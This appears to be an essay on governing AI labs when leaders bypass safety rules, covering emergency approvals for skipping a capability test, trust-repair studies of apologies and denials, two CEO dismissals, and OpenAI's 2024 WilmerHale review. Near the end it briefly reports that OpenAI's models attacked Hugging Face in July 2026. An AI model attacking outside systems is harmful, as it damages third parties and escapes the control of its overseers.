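In an emergency, written documentation can follow spoken approval. An American doctor can get the regulator's permission by telephone to give a dying patient an experimental drug, and then has 15 working days to submit a written application. A lab could similarly accept a director's spoken approval and require the written reason within a day. It should not let the executive act first and seek approval afterwards, because a refusal would come too late to prevent the action.

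### An urgent request

Suppose attackers find a way to make a developer's chatbot reveal other users' conversations. An updated model fixes the flaw, but the developer's rules require a five-day test of whether any new model can help someone build a biological weapon. The head of product asks to release the update immediately.

If the company handles this well, she sends half a page to the director on call by ten o'clock. The director phones the head of testing, who doesn't report to the head of product, and learns that about one in 100 updates of this size has failed the full test, and that a one-day version of the test catches four out of five of those failures. The director also learns that the company could switch off the leaking feature immediately, which would stop most, but not all, of the leaks.

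If the update passes the short test, the chance that it would fail the full test drops from 1% to about 0.2%. The director therefore refuses a release on Monday but allows one on Tuesday if the update passes the short test. The company must switch the feature off until the release and keep its biology filters on their strictest setting afterward. The full test continues, and permission ends on Friday evening. If the update hasn't passed the full test by then, the company must restore the old model. Safety staff can read the entry by Monday afternoon, the other directors learn of the decision that night, and the company publishes an account two months later.

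Some users lose their privacy on Monday because the director said no. She should admit that in her written reasons, since it is a downside of running the short test.

If the company handles the request badly, the head of product messages an engineer that "legal is fine with it" and the update goes out on Monday. The update turns out to be harmless, and users benefit from getting it a day earlier. But the company did not know that beforehand, and nobody can later establish whether anyone asked the lawyers. In spring, another team cites this release as a precedent for skipping the same test on a much larger update, with no emergency.

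The company could also handle an exception badly while producing every required document. For example, the head of product might fill in the form on Wednesday but date it Monday, have her deputy approve it, and let the exception last "until further notice". An auditor who checked only that the form existed would find nothing wrong.

### Apologies and denials

Once a leader has bypassed a rule, the first step is to find out whether he did it by mistake or on purpose. Psychologists distinguish breaches of competence, which make people doubt someone's skill or knowledge, from breaches of integrity, which make them doubt his principles. An executive who misread the rule about reviews committed a breach of competence, while one who understood it and lied about the lawyers committed a breach of integrity.

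The best-known experiments on repairing trust suggest that honest mistakes and deliberate breaches call for opposite responses. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter had heard that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's gains, in some versions because she didn't know the tax code well enough and in others deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

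An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when the issue was the job candidate's knowledge, but the reverse was generally true when the issue was her honesty. The pattern appeared on three of the five measures, including whether students would hire her. Neither response seems to have fully restored trust.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. Even competent people make mistakes, so people infer little about competence from one mistake and can believe a promise to do better. But they assume that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so admitting to one dishonest act is very damaging, and later good behaviour barely helps.

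In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent. The same pattern appeared on four of the five measures. Students generally trusted her less if the ruling showed that her answer had been false, but the drop was tiny when the offence was deliberate. On most measures, including perceived integrity, they rated a guilty accountant who had lied about as highly as one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and think managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty.

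*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two further laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which refusing to comment was a poor response to both kinds of breach. A refusal neither disputes guilt, as a denial does, nor promises improvement, as an apology does. Fuoli et al. extended the research from individuals to organisations and found that a denial repaired trust better than an apology even when the evidence of guilt was strong.

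Other experiments had different results. In four studies of customers whom a business had let down twice, apologies worked better for breaches of integrity, and promises that the problem wouldn't recur worked better for breaches of competence. A pilot study in sport found no sign that the best response depended on the kind of breach. When researchers tested ways for employers to make up for broken promises to staff, every response helped except denying the breach, and full reparation helped most. In another experiment, with 368 people, an apology for an ethical failure had opposing effects. People found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, but it also confirmed who was responsible.

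None of these studies exactly repeats the accountant experiments, so they are better seen as limits on the finding than as failures to replicate it. The results may differ partly because of what the audience already knew. The students had only heard a rumour about a stranger, whereas an employee whose company has broken a promise to her knows that it did. If so, a denial by the executive with the laptop might reassure customers but infuriate the engineer who saw him copy the weights. That can't explain everything, since a denial also worked in the organisational experiment even when the evidence was strong.

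The experiments measure how much people trust someone, not how much they should, so they don't justify denying everything. A lie that restores trust leaves a lab with a dishonest leader whom people now believe. Directors should therefore give little weight to how convincing an executive sounds and should get the records.

People judging a leader's breach should also consider how he explains it. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who spent 18 months investigating Altman, says Altman attributes his reputation for dishonesty to a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict. That may be true, but Altman would have reason to say it either way, because it turns a complaint about integrity into one about management skills, for which people readily accept an apology.

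Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than words. Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe (2005) found that people trusted an organisation more after a scandal if it volunteered for monitoring and penalties, but not if someone else imposed them. A chief executive who has skipped a review could therefore propose that an independent director must approve his next three launches. He would give up some power, and the director's control would protect the public even if nobody believed he was sorry.

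### Two dismissed chief executives

Dismissal is a board's strongest sanction, but a board can apply it too leniently, as McDonald's did in November 2019. The board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee, which company policy forbade. He said there had been no other such relationships. The board classified the dismissal as without cause, so he kept severance pay and shares that press reports valued at around $40 million.

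In July 2020 an anonymous tip led McDonald's to investigate Easterbrook again. It found evidence on its servers of sexual relationships with three more employees, one of whom had received a large grant of shares with his approval. Investigators had searched his phone the first time, but he had deleted the emails from it. McDonald's sued him, and in December 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million and apologised. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined him $400,000 for misleading investors. The SEC also found that McDonald's should have told investors it had used its discretion to let him keep the money, but did not fine the company, partly because McDonald's had cooperated and recovered his pay.

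Nestlé, the Swiss food company, was harsher from the start. In September 2025 it dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, after a year in the job because he had hidden a romantic relationship with a direct subordinate, and it gave him no exit package. Its chairman and its lead independent director had overseen the investigation, with help from outside lawyers.

Nestlé's response looks better because it paid no severance to a chief executive who had broken a rule he was supposed to enforce. But an earlier internal inquiry into staff complaints had found nothing to support them. At both companies the truth came out because an employee or tipster persisted and somebody investigated again, so a board should treat its first finding about a chief executive as provisional. It should also withhold his severance until it has searched records that he can't delete, since McDonald's got its money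 back only after a lawsuit that took more than a year.

Both men broke rules about relationships at work, not safety rules, and neither claimed that the breach benefited the public. An AI executive who skips a review to beat a careless rival will have more defenders, and a board may find him harder to replace. If directors want an option between dismissing him and doing nothing, they need smaller sanctions ready, such as cancelling his bonus or removing his power to approve launches for a year.

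### What is known about staff

Most of this research examines whether people will trust the person who broke the rule. A developer also needs to know whether its engineers will follow the rule afterwards, but there is much less evidence about that. Kahkonen developed a scale for measuring how well trust repair works among employees within organisations. This is an improvement on asking students about a stranger, but it still measures opinions rather than conduct.

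These cases don't show which responses repair a breach. McDonald's workers in ten American cities walked out over sexual harassment in 2018, before Easterbrook's dismissal, and in 2021 the company announced compulsory anti-harassment training in its restaurants worldwide. No published figures separate the effect of the training from the effect of recovering Easterbrook's pay. Within weeks of Freixe's dismissal from Nestlé, his successor announced 16,000 job cuts, which would hide any effect of the dismissal in a staff survey. Dominic Cummings never apologised, so his case can't show what an apology would have done.

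Rosie Campbell still worked at OpenAI when Altman came back. She testified that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described a gradual change over several years, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the board's failure to remove him.

Until there is better data, a lab has to rely on what is plausible. Staff who know about a breach probably need to hear which rule the leader broke, what consequences he faced and whether the rule still applies. Anyone who carried out the bypass on his orders needs to know that they can refuse next time. The lab should also protect whoever reported the breach, since colleagues will watch how that person is treated as closely as they watch how the leader is. A private settlement with the leader can't do any of this, however severe its terms.

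### The 2024 review at OpenAI

Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023 came with a promise to find out what had gone wrong. That December, OpenAI (2023) announced that two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm was to review the events around Altman's dismissal and his and Greg Brockman's removal from the board, along with management and governance problems that people had raised with the old directors.

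WilmerHale worked for three months, conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary and returned Altman to the board. WilmerHale had found a breakdown in trust between him and the previous directors. It concluded that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

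That last phrase settles very little, because a chief executive could mislead his directors about a safety review without *obliging* them to dismiss him. WilmerHale also judged that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described the directors' reasons. But the summary contains nothing on whether the accusation was true, what Altman told directors about the deployment safety board, or whether that board's records matched what he said.

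Nieman Lab (2024) quoted a complaint in The Verge that the summary was "frustratingly light on details". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press. Altman apologised for his manner in one dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care", but he did not apologise for misleading anyone.

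Two years later Farrow reported that OpenAI had no full report to release, because WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He told The Verge that many legal experts found this extraordinary, and contrasted it with the firm's work on Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, though Farrow said Altman may have been misinformed.

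Avoiding a written report is defensible. Witnesses may speak more freely, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended, so his lawyers might have obtained anything written down. But the secrecy mostly postponed the problem, because the same allegations came out in court in 2026, through depositions about events that witnesses could only partly remember.

The committee's independence is also questionable. Taylor and Summers didn't report to Altman and had played no part in the events, so they were more independent than Enron's lawyers in 2001. But they had joined the board in the deal that brought him back, and a damning report would have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the board added, in defence of its conclusions, that it had found Altman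 "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. His behaviour towards directors who had just reviewed his honesty is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors.

The review led OpenAI to add three directors, tighten its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. None of the listed changes gave directors direct access to the safety board's decisions, which would have ended their reliance on the chief executive's account of them.

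OpenAI promised to be more open about its next big investigation. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it said outside advisers would take part, the board's safety committee would oversee the work, and it would publish a technical report "of our learnings for everyone", according to Fortune (2026). A company can more easily publish what its models did than what its chief executive said. Still, in 2024 OpenAI could have published the dates of the disputed safety reviews without exposing any witness.
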